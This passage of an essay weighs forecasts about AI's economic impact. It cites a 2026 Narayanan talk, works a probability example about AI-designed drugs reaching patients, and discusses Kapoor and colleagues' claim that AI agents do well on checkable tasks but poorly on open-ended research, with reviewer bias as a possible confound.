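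Narayanan (2026) took a similar position in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk to machine learning researchers that July. He told them to take seriously the possibility that AI will improve itself, but said that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that AI will be able to design most new drugs within ten years, and a 10% chance that, if it can, patients will be taking those drugs by then. The chance of both is 2%. Raising the capability forecast to 29% raises the chance of both only to 2.9%. To raise it much further, the reader would have to change their mind about clinical trials, and evidence that experts underestimate machines gives no reason to do so. Someone could accuse people who doubt that the drugs will reach patients quickly of wanting institutions to be slow, but that would be a different bias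 and would need its own evidence.

Kapoor and colleagues do make one claim about capability. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and its performance on open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. Status threat could affect this claim, since the reviewers were judging how well machines did work much like their own. A study could test this by giving reviewers a mixture of papers by people and machines without telling them which were which.
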